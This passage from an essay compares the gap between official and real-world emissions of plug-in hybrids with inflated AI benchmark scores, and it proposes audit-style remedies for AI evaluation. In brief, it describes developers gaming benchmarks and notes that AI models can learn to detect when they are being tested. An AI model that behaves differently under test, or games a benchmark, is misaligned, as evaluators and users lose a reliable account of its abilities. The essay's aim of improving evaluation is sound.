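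The meter readings roughly match this. Díaz and colleagues report that plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 emitted 265% more than their official figures. The excess was 323% for those registered in 2022 and 401% for those registered in 2023, which means the 2023 cars emitted about five times their official figures. They attribute the gap mainly to the assumed share of electric driving. In the formula, measuring $c$ perfectly can't correct a wrong $U$.

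The rules also assume a higher $U$ for cars with a longer electric range. If a bigger battery raises $U$ from 0.85 to 0.90 but drivers charge no more often, the official figure falls by a third, to 15 grams, while road emissions stay the same. A carmaker can therefore lower its official average without manipulating the laboratory test.

Including plug-in hybrids also changes how makes compare. Volvo's average gap was about 16% when they were excluded, slightly below the average for all makes, but 163% when they were included, the largest of any make.

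The EU lowered the assumed electric share in 2025 and plans another correction for 2027. In June 2026, however, a preliminary draft in the European Parliament proposed suspending future corrections, according to newmobility.news' *ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (2026). The Commission must also determine by the end of 2026 whether it can use the meters to adjust each company's results from 2030, so that a company's growing gap would no longer help it meet its limit. The gap has been measured precisely, but the EU may still not act on it.

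### What carries over to AI

Carmakers and AI developers can get flattering test results in closely similar ways. Testing a car without its mirrors is like entering a special chat version of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, as Meta did. Tuning an engine for the driving cycle is like training a model on the test task, and both can bring users some real benefit. Volkswagen's software detected when a car was being tested. AI models can also detect tests, but a model may learn to do this without anyone intending it.

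The analogy between vehicle tests and AI benchmarks is weaker here because the true value is harder to establish for AI. Fuel use can be measured in litres both in the laboratory and on the road. The quality of legal advice or a software repair has no such agreed unit, and two experts may disagree about whether a model succeeded, as METR found with software maintainers.

A fuel meter also records what the engine burned without relying on anyone's judgment. An AI company can count its customers' requests, but often neither the company nor the customers can tell whether the answers were right. The company could count complaints or accepted answers instead, but customers can approve of wrong answers, so these counts would be new proxies for developers to target.

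The EU can fine a carmaker, refuse to let it sell a car and require a meter in every vehicle. ARC Prize and Epoch AI have no such powers and depend on companies for access to closed models. A government could make some of this access compulsory, but it would still have to decide what to measure.

A car also has a narrow purpose, which is to cover a distance, and fuel use per kilometre is one measure of how efficiently it does so. Even so, a single figure failed badly for plug-in hybrids, because their fuel use depends on how often people drive them on electricity. A general AI model has thousands of uses, and any overall score depends on assumptions about how much each one matters.

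AI evaluators have some advantages over emissions regulators. They can keep test items secret, write new ones every month and run an unchanged old model on a new test. The New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) was public, and the EU last amended it in the 1990s.

| Remedy for cars | AI counterpart | How well it corresponds |
|---|---|---|
| More realistic laboratory test | New or corrected benchmark | Well, and evaluators can replace tests faster |
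| Strict rules for the test car | Standard harness, and scores only for the released model | Well |
| Road test with a maximum gap | Audit on fresh tasks from real work, with a maximum gap | Partly, since ARC Prize's limits compare puzzles with other puzzles |
| Checks on cars already in use | Retests of the model that customers get | Well for open models, less so for closed ones |
| Fuel meter in every car | Records of success in ordinary use | Poorly, except for tasks with a clear outcome |
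| Limits adjusted for the measured gap | Scores discounted for measured inflation | Only where an audit has measured the inflation |

Something like a fuel meter is probably most feasible for software repair. Projects already record which changes their maintainers accept and which they later reverse, so an evaluator could compare the acceptance and reversal rates of a model's changes with its benchmark score. The evaluator would need to know which model wrote each change and how much a person corrected it. The rates would also depend on who used the model and for what, just as a plug-in hybrid's emissions depend on how often its owner charges it.
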